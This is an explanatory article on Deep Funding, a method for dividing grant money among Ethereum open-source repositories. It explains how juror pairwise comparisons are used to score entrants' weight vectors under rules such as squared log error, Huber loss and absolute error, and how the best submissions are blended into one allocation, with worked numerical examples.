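# Deep Funding: scoring and combining allocation models with a small sample of juror comparisons

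## What Deep Funding is and what the jury does

Deep Funding is a method of dividing grant money among open-source software projects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in December 2024 and gave $250,000 to try it, with $170,000 going to the projects and the rest to prizes for the people whose models would be used to divide the money. Any person or team may enter by submitting a share for every project on the list, using any method. A jury of people who know the field then compares a small number of the projects in pairs, and the submissions that agree best with the jury determine the split.

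Deep Funding asks how much of the credit for some outcome Y belongs to project X. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), an overview from the organisation that runs many of Ethereum's grant rounds, contrasts this with the larger question "how much did project X contribute to humanity?" The smaller question has an answer between 0 and 1, and somebody who works on Y can attempt it. No committee could answer it for every dependency, because Gitcoin puts the first map of Ethereum's software at about 40,000 links between a piece of code and something it relies on. A model can fill in all of them in an afternoon, but nobody would have reason to trust the result without some check by people.

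Buterin describes this division of labour as AI being the engine and humans the steering wheel. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, written by the current round's organisers, describes it as using a small amount of careful human judgement to select among AI systems, which then make the many decisions people have no time for.

Buterin had published the economic reasoning a month before the proposal, in an essay on what he calls "info finance". In his definition, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), you "start from a fact that you want to know" and then design a market that draws the information out of its participants. The full essay, reprinted as Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance*, adds that AI makes very small markets workable. An expert will not spend days on a question to earn a few hundred dollars, but AI traders can produce fairly good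 information even where only $10 changes hands. The essay also takes up an idea of the economist Robin Hanson for communities that trust a slow and expensive process to settle questions, which in Deep Funding is the jury. People predict what the process would decide, and the process itself is run only occasionally.

### The three kinds of weight

Deep Funding gives money to repositories. A repository is the code base of one open-source project, usually hosted on GitHub. *Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) arranges the repositories in a graph with the Ethereum ecosystem at the top. Directly below it are the seed repositories, which receive a share of the whole fund. Below each seed repository are its dependencies, the other software it builds on.

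A seed repository's weight is its share of the fund. Each entrant submits a weight vector, which lists the weights of all seed repositories and sums to 1. Each seed repository also has an originality score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its money that it keeps. Yeung and colleagues suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, because Brave is a modified copy of Chromium, and 0.8 for the programming language Solidity, whose developers try to depend on little else. The rest of a repository's money goes to its dependencies according to another set of weights, which sum to 1 within that repository.

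The organisers illustrate this with go-ethereum, a program for running an Ethereum node. In a fund of $350,000, a weight of 0.1 gives it $35,000. At an originality score of 0.8 it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000. A dependency with a quarter of the credit in go-ethereum's own list would get $1,750 of that, and if other seed repositories also use it, it collects something from each of them. Written generally, with F for the fund, w for a seed repository's weight, o for its originality score and v for a dependency's weight within it:

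- the seed repository keeps F × w × o;
- the dependency receives F × w × (1 − o) × v from that seed repository, added up over all the seed repositories that use it.

The example uses a weight of 0.1 only to keep the numbers round. When the organisers published it, the top two repositories were the developer toolkit Foundry at 3.3% and go-ethereum at 3.1%. At that weight, go-ethereum would receive $10,850 before subtracting its dependencies' share. An equal split among the round's 98 repositories would give each about 1%.

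Because the numbers multiply, a mistake high in the graph changes the amounts below it. If the jury put go-ethereum's originality at 0.5 instead of 0.8, its dependencies would share $17,500 instead of $7,000, even if nobody's opinion of those dependencies changed. The graph itself can also be wrong. Yeung and colleagues report that maintainers complained of both missing dependencies and long lists of irrelevant ones. Gitcoin warns that the graph leaves out documentation, research and community work because it only maps code.

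### What a juror does

A juror looks at two repositories and says which one is more valuable to Ethereum, and how many times more. This answer is called a juror comparison, and the "how many times more" is its multiplier. One level down, the juror compares how much two dependencies matter to a given seed repository. The organisers chose this form because it lets a juror focus on one concrete choice, whereas most people would be guessing if asked for a percentage of all Ethereum. Comparisons also translate directly into weights. A juror who calls A five times as valuable as B is in effect claiming that A's weight should be five times B's, and anyone can check a submitted weight vector against that claim.

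The first juries were small. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025), written by a volunteer who helped design the procedure, reports 611 votes from 51 jurors over the winter and spring of 2025, on seed repositories and dependencies combined. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg) reports about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in the first phase of collection, which took roughly nine months. Jurors joined by invitation. For each comparison, they saw two randomly chosen repositories, the question, and a box for the multiplier.

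The jurors' answers were rough. Their median multiplier was 5, but when Niemerg fitted a single set of weights to all the comparisons, the median ratio between two projects was only 1.8. Jurors also disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. That answer gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding once it was reconciled with the rest of the data. Niemerg points out that the juror could not have known this, because the interface didn't show jurors the consequences of their answers.

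For the current round he built a new application, Verdict, which opened to the public in December 2025. Anyone with an ENS name (a readable name for an Ethereum account) can now serve as a juror. Jurors first pick the three repositories they find most valuable and receive seven more at random, any of which they can swap for another random one. They are then asked to compare ten pairs from this set, with the option to skip, and to estimate the originality of three repositories. The organisers expect each question to take 2 to 20 minutes. A committee, for now one of the round's operators and two people who help them with the jury, reads the written reasons and accepts only the comparisons it finds well argued.

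Two additions to Verdict affect what a juror comparison now measures. Jurors see a summary of each repository written by a language model, which they praised more than anything else in the application. Beside each pair, they also see an AI model's choice and multiplier. Niemerg meant this suggestion as an anchor for people who had no sense of what a reasonable multiplier would be, which is a fair reason given the record of the first phase. But the suggestion makes jurors' answers less independent of AI than those of 2025.

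Dependencies needed a different treatment. The raw lists for the current round contained 13,099 pairs of a repository and a dependency, and an automated filter removed most of them as unused or indirect. Maintainers now get a table of weights filled in by an AI model and correct the ones they think are wrong. Almost all the dependency data came from sessions in which an organiser met with a maintainer in person or on a call.

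### Why the jury judges only a sample

The 98 repositories form 4,753 possible pairs. At 2 to 20 minutes per pair, one juror would need about 160 to 1,600 hours to compare them all, not counting dependencies. Expert time is scarce. Buterin reposted Verdict's launch and it drew a good deal of traffic, but after about three months roughly 20 people had completed the whole procedure.

To explain how they get around this problem, the organisers often describe a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can manage only 100. Several models grade all 1,000. The teacher compares each model's grades with her own on the 100 she graded, then uses the closest model's grades for the other 900.

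This only works if the models' builders do not know which 100 she graded. An entrant who knew which pairs the jury had judged could work carefully on those, enter anything for the rest, and score as well as someone who had worked on every repository. Yeung and colleagues compare the honest entrant to a student who has to study every topic because any of them may be in the exam. So the organisers hold out some of the jury's comparisons and use them for the final ranking. In the trial of late 2025, the public file contained 628 comparisons. The organisers say that 407 of these were used for training or for the ranking shown during the contest, which leaves 221 for the final ranking.

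Besides secrecy, the method requires the judged items to resemble the unjudged ones, which is why the checks are random in the original proposal. Verdict deliberately departs from this by having jurors nominate three favourites, so the comparisons lean towards famous repositories. Niemerg argues that errors there matter most because those repositories will receive the most money. This leaves less evidence about small repositories, where an entrant's weights are hardest to check by other means.

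Gasquez has competed in these contests and written at length about their data. In *Deep Funding*, he asks why the organisers, if they are going to collect enough comparisons to connect all the repositories, don't compute the weights from those and pay the projects directly. This is a serious alternative for a few dozen seed repositories. Connecting 98 repositories takes at least 97 comparisons, but with so few, one careless multiplier could shift a large part of the fund, which is likely when jurors disagree as often as these did. The alternative isn't feasible for thousands of dependencies, because nobody has enough comparisons to connect them.

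### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

| When | Round | Repositories | Money for repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Open contest | 34 seed repositories, about 4,300 repositories in all | $170,000 committed |
| Late 2025 | Trial run | 45 seed repositories | Amount not stated |
| From October 2025 | Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24) | 98 seed repositories and their dependencies | $350,000 |

The 2025 contest began with the full design, including dependencies. By autumn, the organisers had narrowed it so that entrants only had to weigh the value to Ethereum of each of 45 seed repositories. This was a far smaller task, although there were more seed repositories than before. All 45 belonged to Protocol Guild, Argot Collective and the Dev Tools Guild, three established groups of Ethereum developers. Entries for this version closed on 6 October 2025.

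The trial run that followed used the same jury data for a modelling contest and a prediction market, which ran alongside each other. In the contest, 30 entries competed for the lowest error against the jury, while traders in the market bet more than $10,000 on how the jury would judge. The organisers describe GG24 as the first round to distribute money by Deep Funding. This seems inconsistent with their account of the trial, in which the winning entry's weights divided funds among the 45 repositories through Drips, a payment-splitting service. Perhaps they mean that GG24 was the first grant round open to outside applicants.

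That round is GG24, in which Gitcoin funded its developer-tools category through two mechanisms. *Quadratic funding*, which tops up small donations from a common pool and favours projects with many donors, got $200,000. Deep Funding got $350,000, which the planning document, *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, reserved for established repositories to move away from allocation by brand and social signalling. An open call and experts' suggestions produced 201 candidates. The trial's winning model chose 80 of them, and the organisers removed those that were inactive or were applications, which left 53. Another 44 repositories carried over from the trial, and the organisers added Deep Funding's own repository by hand, bringing the total to 98. Market prices set the weights this time, although Gitcoin's *About This Round* lets the operators overrule them if they suspect manipulation.

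Buterin has stayed broadly in favour. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that in March 2026 he praised the method for rewarding merit and for keeping human agency while using AI. He also thought it had a "stable era" feel because it assumes a large community will agree to put its money through a single mechanism.

GG24 has run well past the October 2025 donation rounds it accompanied. At the time of the organisers' update, it had about 500 evaluations from 50 people and only $1,500 in trades. Its modelling contest was still running in the spring of 2026. In the thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas posted a method for the dependency weights. Another entrant, Ash, described work from April and May and gave scores from the public ranking only, as the held-out scoring was still to come. The round will end when the next one, GG25,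 ends. Only then will the organisers publish the evaluations, settle the traders' profits and losses, and fix what each repository receives. None of these posts gives a final allocation of the $350,000.

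## How a weight vector is scored against juror comparisons

An entrant's score depends on ratios. Wherever a juror has compared two repositories, the scoring rule sets the ratio of the entrant's two weights against the juror's multiplier, and the score is the average size of the mismatch. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a thread of entrants' write-ups, gives the exact measure for the contest on 45 repositories that closed in October 2025. It takes four steps:

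1. Divide the entrant's weight for one repository by the weight for the other, and take the natural logarithm. This is the log ratio.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the juror's multiplier, with a minus sign if the juror preferred the other repository.
3. Subtract the second number from the first and square the result.
4. Average these squares over all the held-out comparisons.

For n held-out comparisons, each with a juror rating repository i at m times repository j, this is:

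score = (1/n) × Σ [ln(wᵢ / wⱼ) − ln m]²

A lower score is better, and 0 means that the entrant matched every juror exactly. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking. kronosapiens analysed the first jury's answers in base 2, and using that base here would multiply every entrant's score by 2.08.

Step 4 weights every comparison equally, so a juror with more held-out answers has more influence on the result. The organisers said in the contest overview that they would divide each juror's answers equally between the training file, the public ranking and the final ranking. But innotech-ai, a competing team, found that one juror had eight answers in the training file and two in the test file, while another's were split about evenly. The jurors therefore didn't influence the final average in the proportions the organisers had announced.

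### An example with three repositories

Suppose the fund covers only repositories A, B and C. Entrant 1 submits weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Entrant 2 submits 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. One juror says A is 4 times as valuable as B, and another says B is twice as valuable as C. Later a third juror says A is 3 times as valuable as C.

| Juror comparison | Log of multiplier | Entrant 1: log ratio | Entrant 1: squared error | Entrant 2: log ratio | Entrant 2: squared error |
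|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 4 times B | 1.386 | 0.511 | 0.766 | 1.386 | 0 |
| B is 2 times C | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.083 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A is 3 times C | 1.099 | 0.916 | 0.033 | 2.079 | 0.962 |

On the first two comparisons, entrant 1 scores about 0.42 and entrant 2 scores 0. The exponential of a score's square root gives the factor by which an entrant's ratios are typically off, so entrant 1's are typically off by a factor of 1.9.

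The third comparison reverses the ranking. Entrant 1 now scores about 0.29 and entrant 2 about 0.32, though neither has changed any weights. Entrant 2 had matched the first two jurors perfectly, which meant giving A 8 times the weight of C. Entrant 1 had hedged on every comparison and happened to be close on A and C.

No set of weights can score 0 on all three answers, because the first two imply a ratio of 8 (4 times 2) and the third juror said 3. The lowest possible score is about 0.11, for weights of about 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15. Gasquez, writing in the same thread as duemelin, found that real jurors' multipliers in the training data often conflicted in this way, although no juror had circular preferences between repositories.

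An entrant who has no opinion and gives each repository a weight of one third scores 1.20. All of that entrant's log ratios are 0, so the score is the average squared log of the jurors' multipliers. A real submission that scores above 1.20 is worse than an equal split.

### Why the rule uses logarithms

Without logarithms, the score would depend on which repository came first in the pair. If a juror rates A at 4 times B and an entrant's ratio is 2, the error is 2. If the pair is reversed, the juror's ratio is 0.25 and the entrant's is 0.5, so the error is 0.25. Taking natural logarithms of the ratios first makes the error 0.69 in both cases.

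Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If A is 4 times B and B is 2 times C, then A should be 8 times C, and in natural logs 1.386 + 0.693 = 2.079. This lets anyone fit weights to a set of comparisons with ordinary linear algebra.

A third effect, which matters more for the money, comes from scoring only the ratios between weights. Halving the weight of a repository that deserves 10% of the fund adds the same penalty per comparison as halving the weight of one that deserves 0.2%. In the GG24 round's fund of $350,000, the first mistake takes $17,500 from a project and the second takes $350. To score well, an entrant has to weight small repositories as carefully as large ones, at least those that jurors might compare. A weight of exactly zero makes the penalty infinite if a juror has compared that repository, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

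An early practice contest, evalscience's *DeepFunding Mini-Contest*, limited the effect of extreme ratios by using shares instead of logs. Entrants predicted how past funding had divided between the two repositories in a pair, and were scored by the mean squared error of the shares. The 3,410 pairs, covering 245 repositories, came from grant records rather than a jury. Shares change little when ratios are extreme. A repository with 99 times the other's funding has 99% of the total, and one with 999 times has 99.9%, so confusing the two adds almost nothing to the error. The natural logs of those ratios differ by about 2.3, as much as the logs of 1 and 10. The mini-contest also needed a separate requirement that predicted ratios be consistent across pairs, which a weight vector satisfies automatically.

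### Repositories nobody compared

A repository without a held-out comparison doesn't appear in the formula. If the example had a fourth repository, D, and the jury had answered only the first two questions, an entrant could submit weights of 8/22, 2/22, 1/22 and 11/22. The ratios among A, B and C would be the same as entrant 2's, so the score would still be 0, and D would receive half the fund.

The same gap can exist between whole groups. If jurors have compared A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, the score depends only on the ratio within each pair, not on how much of the fund each pair gets. An entrant can put 99% on A and B together, or 1%, without changing the score.

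Keeping the judged pairs secret gives entrants a reason to estimate D carefully, but it doesn't show the organisers whether anyone did. If no juror compared D with anything, a careful estimate and a wild one score the same, and either can be part of the winning submission.

### Computing jury-fitted weights

In the three-repository example, the jury-fitted weights, which are the weights that best fit the comparisons, are 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15. The calculation uses the logarithm of each weight, called the repository's log score. Each comparison gives an equation: A's log score minus B's should be ln 4, B's minus C's should be ln 2, and A's minus C's should be ln 3. No three log scores satisfy all three equations, so least squares chooses the ones with the smallest total squared error. In that solution, each repository's log score is the average, over its comparisons, of the other repository's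 log score plus the log multiplier in its own favour.

When every pair has exactly one comparison, as here, the solution is short. Adding the same number to all the log scores changes no ratio, so we can make them sum to 0. Then:

- A's log score is (ln 4 + ln 3) / 3 = 0.828
- B's log score is (−ln 4 + ln 2) / 3 = −0.231
- C's log score is (−ln 2 − ln 3) / 3 = −0.597

Undoing the logarithms gives 2.29, 0.79 and 0.55, and dividing each by their total gives the weights. Together, these two steps are called a softmax. duemelin did the same for the real contest, using a numerical optimiser on 374 comparisons among the 45 repositories. The best fit had a mean squared error of 4.22, which means the ratios between weights typically differed from the jurors' answers by a factor of nearly 8, even though the weights were chosen only to match those answers.

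duemelin calls this a Bradley-Terry model, after a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. The two are close relatives. Both give every item a hidden score and both look only at differences between scores. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model, however, uses only who won. It sets the probability that a juror prefers A to B at A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, and then finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. In the example, A won both of its comparisons, so the model would push A's weight towards 100% without ever settling. The least-squares version uses the multipliers and gives A 63%. innotech-ai describe it as a continuous variant of Bradley-Terry, equivalent to ridge regression on logarithms. Ridge regression is least squares with a small penalty on large scores, which pulls the weights slightly towards equality.

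Fitted weights are less spread out than the jurors' answers because opposite answers cancel. If one juror says A is 5 times B and another says B is 5 times A, the fit gives A and B equal weight. This may explain why the first jury's median multiplier of 5 shrank to 1.8 in the fitted weights. If each juror has a 72% chance of picking A, two jurors will disagree 40% of the time, as the first jury did. If each also says their pick is 5 times the other, least squares gives a ratio of about 2.1. Disagreement alone can therefore account for most of the gap, even if every juror reported the difference as they saw it. *Lessons from Building Verdict* instead attributes the gap to jurors overestimating differences.

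### Why the comparisons must connect

Least squares can place two repositories on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links them. When D has no comparisons, the equations don't determine its log score, so another part of the method has to. A very small ridge penalty sets D's log score to 0, the average of the other three. Ordinary gradient descent does the same if it starts from equal weights. D then receives 22% of the fund, the second-largest share, ahead of B's 17% and C's 12%, even though no juror compared it with anything.

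This is less of a problem when jurors have compared every repository at least a few times, but the results are still fragile where few comparisons connect one group of repositories to another. Gasquez found groups in the trial data that were connected through a few "anchor" repositories, such as the software library alloy, so a handful of answers about an anchor shifts the results for every repository connected through it.

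Some repositories in GG24 don't appear in the public comparisons, so entrants have had to find weights for them another way. Limonada based the weights on each repository's characteristics and place in Ethereum, then blended them with the fitted scale. Umer Farooq proposed taking weights for isolated repositories from a reference list. Both methods are sensible, but the weights they give these repositories rest on the entrant's opinion, without any jury evidence.

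### Huber loss and extreme multipliers

Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight. One juror rated Solidity at 999 times Remix. For an entrant who had put the ratio at 3, the squared error on this comparison is 33.7. If the juror had said 5, it would have been 0.26, so a single extreme answer counts as much as about 130 ordinary ones. It adds a large error to every cautious entrant's score. An entrant who had put the ratio at 30 would have a squared error of only 12.3, and would gain on the other entrants for reasons that have little to do with Solidity.

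Large multipliers affect jury-fitted weights just as strongly. When Gasquez removed one juror who often gave large multipliers, the fitted weights changed by a third on average, though that juror's 17 answers made up about 4% of the data.

Huber loss is the usual remedy. It squares small errors and grows only in a straight line for large ones. For an error u and a threshold δ, it is:

- ½u², if u is no larger than δ in either direction;
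- δ × (|u| − ½δ), otherwise.

Suppose three jurors say A is 3 times as valuable as B and a fourth says 999 times. The plain average of the four multipliers is 252. Least squares on logarithms gives 12.8, so taking logarithms already removes most of the outlier's effect. Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives 4.2. If the fourth juror had said 99 instead, the least-squares result would fall to 7.2, but the Huber result would still be 4.2, because an answer's influence stops growing once its error exceeds the threshold.

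Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 raises the fitted ratio from 3.5 to 5.8. A software pipeline that one GG24 entrant posted uses 1 by default, with a suggested range of 0.5 to 2. The right value depends on whether a large multiplier is a mistake or a considered opinion, which can't be determined from the data. If a juror really believes that Solidity matters hundreds of times more than Remix, Huber loss discards most of the difference he meant to report.

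For small repositories, Huber loss behaves like squared error because both work on ratios. But when jurors disagree sharply about an obscure project, the most extreme jurors can move the project's weight a long way under squared error. Under Huber loss, the weight stays closer to the majority's judgments.

### Absolute error against jury-fitted weights

Later GG24 entrants describe a rule in two stages. The organisers first fit one weight vector to the jury's comparisons, using Huber loss on log ratios. An entrant's score is then the sum, over all 98 repositories, of the absolute difference between the entrant's weight and the jury-fitted weight. In Farooq's notation, with w for the entrant's weights and w* for the jury's:

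score = Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ*|

The jury's multipliers now affect the score only through the fitted weights. If the Huber stage has limited an extreme answer's influence on those weights, the score does not separately penalize entrants for failing to match that answer.

In the three-repository example, Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives the same fit as least squares, because no error in the fit exceeds 0.33. Against 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15, entrant 1 scores 0.26 and entrant 2 scores 0.19. The ranking is the opposite of the one that squared log error produces from the same three comparisons:

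| Rule, with all three comparisons | Entrant 1 | Entrant 2 | Better entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of log ratios | 0.294 | 0.321 | 1 |
| Mean Huber loss, threshold 1 | 0.147 | 0.160 | 1 |
| Mean Huber loss, threshold 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.122 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute errors against fitted weights | 0.260 | 0.194 | 2 |

Entrant 2's big mistake concerned C, which has little weight, and under absolute error that costs little. Entrant 1 gave too little to A, where most of the money is. (The rules also differ in what they reward under uncertainty: squared error favours the average log multiplier an entrant expects, while absolute error favours something nearer the median weight.)

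Half of this score is the share of the fund that would go to different repositories than under the jury-fitted weights. That share is 13% for entrant 1 and about 10% for entrant 2. Anas reports a score of 0.477 for a model of the GG24 seed repositories, tested by leaving out one repository at a time. At that score, about 24% of $350,000 would go to different repositories.

The drawback is that small repositories barely affect the score. As Farooq points out, the repositories with the most weight dominate the sum. Halving a 10% weight adds 0.05 to an entrant's score and halving a 0.2% weight adds 0.001, whereas squared log error would treat the two alike. An entrant can give dozens of minor projects roughly the same weight with little effect on the score, even though a project that relies on $700 from this fund would lose half that money if its weight were halved.

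Fitting first also means that each new comparison can change every repository's target weight. Before the third juror answered, the fitted weights were 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, so B had 18%. Afterwards B had 22%, although the third juror hadn't mentioned B. GG24's jury data keeps arriving during the contest. According to Anas, some of it updates the public ranking and the rest is held back for the final score, so the weights entrants are trying to match keep changing.

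### Which rule applied in which round

| Contest | What the jury's answers become | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Open contest, first half of 2025 | Separate comparisons | Squared error adapted to comparisons |
| Contest on 45 repositories, to October 2025 | Separate comparisons | Mean squared error of log ratios |
| Market on the same 45 repositories | Weights fitted with Huber loss | None: traders' profit or loss |
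| GG24 seed repositories | Weights fitted with Huber loss | Sum of absolute errors |
| GG24 originality scores | Average of jurors' scores | Absolute error |
| GG24 dependencies | Weights within each seed repository | Sum of absolute errors |

*Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, a post by one of the organisers, describes the first contest's custom script, which uses a form of least-squares error "adapted for dealing with comparisons". In July 2025, an entrant called summer called it the competition's "Logit Cost Function" and said that log ratios match its form. The error is therefore very likely squared error on log ratios, though neither source gives the formula.

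The scoring method is best documented for the contest on 45 repositories. Yeung and colleagues, who helped to run it, write that they kept the "L2 norm in log-space" for the modelling contest and chose Huber loss for the prediction market. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared errors, so on a fixed set of comparisons it ranks entrants in the same order as duemelin's mean squared error. The contest and the market therefore applied different formulas to the same jury's answers, so the weight vector that scored best in the contest might not have been the best guide to the market's payout.

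Entrants disagree about how the GG24 seed-repository contest is scored. collinsaondongu and another early entrant say it applies Huber loss directly to the jury's comparisons. Anas and Farooq, who posted later, both say it uses the sum of absolute errors. Either the rule changed, or the early entrants confused the formula for fitting the jury's weights with the one for scoring entrants' weights.

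collinsaondongu's results favour the second explanation. He rated repositories by hand from 28 to 100 and turned the ratings into weights with a softmax, using a "temperature" setting to control how far apart the weights were. His score improved at every step as he lowered the temperature from 35 to 4. At 4, Solidity had 37% of all the weight, and a repository rated 100 had about 65 million times the weight of one rated 28. The first jury's form stopped at a multiplier of 1,024. If the score used log ratios, even one comparison between the top and bottom of his list would have been ruinous. Under absolute error those tiny weights cost him almost nothing. It remains possible that jurors had simply compared few of his lowest-rated repositories by then.

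The scoring rules for the other two GG24 contests are clearer. For the dependency contest, Anas's thread gives the same sum of absolute errors. For the originality contest, a write-up on Gitcoin's forum titled *it says i cant embed media in my post but i dont* gives the rule as absolute error against hidden jury averages. It also notes that the organisers' baseline predictions centred on 0.51, while the jury's scores centred near 0.77. An entrant who kept the baseline would have been off by about 0.26 on a typical repository, an error that would send about a quarter of that repository's money to its dependencies instead.

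Unlike these contests, Gitcoin's GG23 challenge had no jury. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that entrants predicted how much money projects would receive in a donation round and were scored by root mean squared error. Random guessing would have produced an error of about 0.04, and the winner's error was 0.016. A good result shows skill at predicting donors' recorded decisions.

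The choice of formula can change a project's income substantially. duemelin's least-squares fit gave 17% to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the documents that specify changes to Ethereum. Gasquez reports that the trial's Huber fit gave it 30%, which jurors found unreasonable. The two fits may have used different comparisons, so the formula may not explain the whole difference. Huber loss limits the influence of outlying answers, but it does not prevent a large weight that most of the comparisons support. Gasquez lists the choice of formula among Deep Funding's open problems because there is no settled process for who makes it or on what grounds.

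## How the best submissions become one allocation

A scoring rule ranks the submissions, but the fund can follow only one set of weights. In 2025 the organisers announced that they would take those weights from a blend of the most accurate submissions, which they also called an ensemble or meta-model. They would divide a $30,000 prize pool according to each submission's share of the blend, so an entrant whose submission made up 30% of it would receive 30% of the pool. This rule rewards entrants for what their weights add to the blend, which can differ a good deal from their place in the ranking.

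### Computing the shares

The announcement did not include a formula for the shares. The usual method in machine learning, known as stacking, is to pick the shares that give the blend the lowest possible score on the jury's comparisons. No share may fall below zero, and together they sum to 1. If the score is squared log error, the computation has four steps:

1. For every juror comparison, subtract the log of the juror's multiplier from each entrant's log ratio. This is the entrant's error.
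2. Multiply each entrant's error by that entrant's share and add up the results. This is the blend's error.
3. Square the blend's errors and average them over all comparisons.
4. Change the shares until this average stops falling.

For two entrants there is an exact answer. Let V₁ and V₂ be their scores, and let C be the average product of their errors on the same comparison. Entrant 1's share is then:

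(V₂ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

A result below 0 or above 1 means that one entrant gets the whole blend.

In the earlier example with repositories A, B and C, entrant 1 scored 0.294 on the three comparisons and entrant 2 scored 0.321. The average product of their errors is −0.060, which is negative because entrant 1 put the ratio of A to C too low and entrant 2 put it too high. Entrant 1's share of the blend is 52%, and the blend gives A, B and C weights of 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. It scores 0.124, far better than either entrant and close to 0.107, the best score any weights can reach on these answers. The two entrants would collect about $15,500 and $14,500.

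### Averaging weights or their logarithms

Step 2 assumes a blend that averages the logarithms of the weights and then rescales the result to sum to 1. Averaging the weights themselves is simpler, and the two methods can give quite different allocations. Suppose one entrant submits (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another submits (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and each has half of the blend:

| Repository | Entrant 1 | Entrant 2 | Plain average | Log average |
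|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Both entrants gave the second repository 20%, yet log averaging raises it to 27%. In a fund of $350,000, that is about $96,000 instead of $70,000. The log average of two shares is the square root of their product, so 0.7 and 0.1 average to 0.26, while 0.2 and 0.2 average to 0.2. The three log averages sum to 0.73, so rescaling them to sum to 1 increases each one. Log averaging therefore moves money from repositories on which the entrants disagree to repositories on which they agree.

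Whether this is a fault depends on what the entrants were estimating. If they meant their numbers as shares of the fund, nobody proposed 27%, and plain averaging is the better summary. But the jury's questions are about ratios. One entrant rated the first repository at 3.5 times the second, and the other rated it at half the second. The log average gives a ratio of 1.3, midway between the two on a log scale, while the plain average gives 2.

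Log averaging also keeps the ratio between two repositories independent of the weights given to others. For example, one entrant might give A 8%, B 2% and other repositories the remaining 90%, while another gives A 20% and B 80%. Their ratios of A to B are 4:1 and 1:4, so the log average gives A and B equal weight. The plain average gives B almost three times A's weight because the second entrant put more of the fund on this pair.

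The drawback of log averaging is that a single very small weight can almost remove a repository from the fund. In collinsaondongu's most extreme submission, the top repository had about 65 million times the weight of the bottom one. If that submission were blended half and half with an equal split, log averaging would still leave a ratio of about 8,000 to 1. Plain averaging would give the bottom repository about 0.5% of the fund, half of what it gets in an equal split. If any entrant with a share in the blend gives a repository a weight of exactly zero, its log average is also zero, whatever weights the others give it.

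The natural way to blend submissions depends on the scoring rule, so an organiser who changes the rule has a reason to change the blend too. Under squared log error, a log average of the submissions never scores worse than they do on average. The same is true of a plain average under GG24's sum of absolute errors.

### Why different errors help and copies do not

With log averaging, the blend's squared error on every comparison equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the spread of their log ratios around the blend's. With equal shares, entrants 1 and 2 have an average score of 0.3074 and a spread of 0.1835, so their blend scores 0.1239. Blending two identical submissions gains nothing because they have no spread.

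For a larger group, suppose N entrants all have the same score V, and let ρ be the average product of two entrants' errors divided by V. It is 1 when they make identical errors and 0 when their errors are unrelated. An equal blend then scores:

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If ρ is 0.3, ten entrants would cut the score to 37% of what each gets alone. If ρ is 0.9, ten would cut it only to 91%, and even a thousand could not get it below 90%.

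In Deep Funding, noise in the jury's answers raises ρ. When a juror carelessly gives a multiplier of 999, every cautious entrant has a large error in the same direction, and blending can't average it away. A log blend is also a weight vector, so it can't beat the jury-fitted weights on the comparisons used to fit them. Therefore, no blend of submissions could have scored below duemelin's 4.22 on the training answers.

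The same arithmetic can give a less accurate entrant a larger prize than a more accurate one. Suppose the leader scores 4, a second entrant scores 5, and the average product of their errors is 4.2. When blended with the leader, the second entrant gets a share of zero because the leader's weights already contain nearly everything useful in theirs. A third entrant scores 6, but the average product of their errors and the leader's is only 3, so they get 25% when blended with the leader. This is a sensible way to reward new information, though it would be hard to explain to the second entrant, who was more accurate than the third but received nothing.

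When two entrants submit exactly the same weights, the method determines their combined share but not how to divide it between them. (A blend with equal shares has a different weakness, since a duplicate entry would raise its owner's share.)

Gasquez offers the clearest evidence from the contest itself that blending helps. He had asked nine language models to compare the 45 repositories in pairs and fitted weights to their 612 answers with the contest's own cost function. He then tried four ways to improve his weights:

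- asking GPT-5 and Claude to adjust them as experts on Ethereum;
- smoothing them;
- reshaping them to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a few large values and many small ones;
- blending two or more of his weight files in log space.

Only the blending improved his score on the final leaderboard. He doesn't say by how much, and the files he combined were all his own, so they probably shared many errors. A blend across entrants would have combined more varied submissions. Ash, whose write-up was one of five to win prizes, combined models trained on different evidence: a Bradley-Terry model of the jurors' answers and a decision-tree model of data about the repositories.

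### Fitting shares to few comparisons

Shares that minimise the score on one set of comparisons may do poorly on another. In the three-repository example, entrant 2 matched the first two jurors exactly, so a blend fitted to those two answers would be 100% entrant 2. Adding the third juror's answer cuts entrant 2's share to 48% and moves more than half of the prize pool to the other entrant.

A real contest has more juror comparisons, but also more shares to fit. The trial run had 30 entries, so a full blend would have had 29 shares to choose freely. The organisers had kept 221 comparisons for the final ranking, which is between seven and eight noisy comparisons per share. Similar entries make the problem worse, because tiny differences between them decide which one gets the share. The rule against negative shares reduces this problem, since it usually sets many shares to zero.

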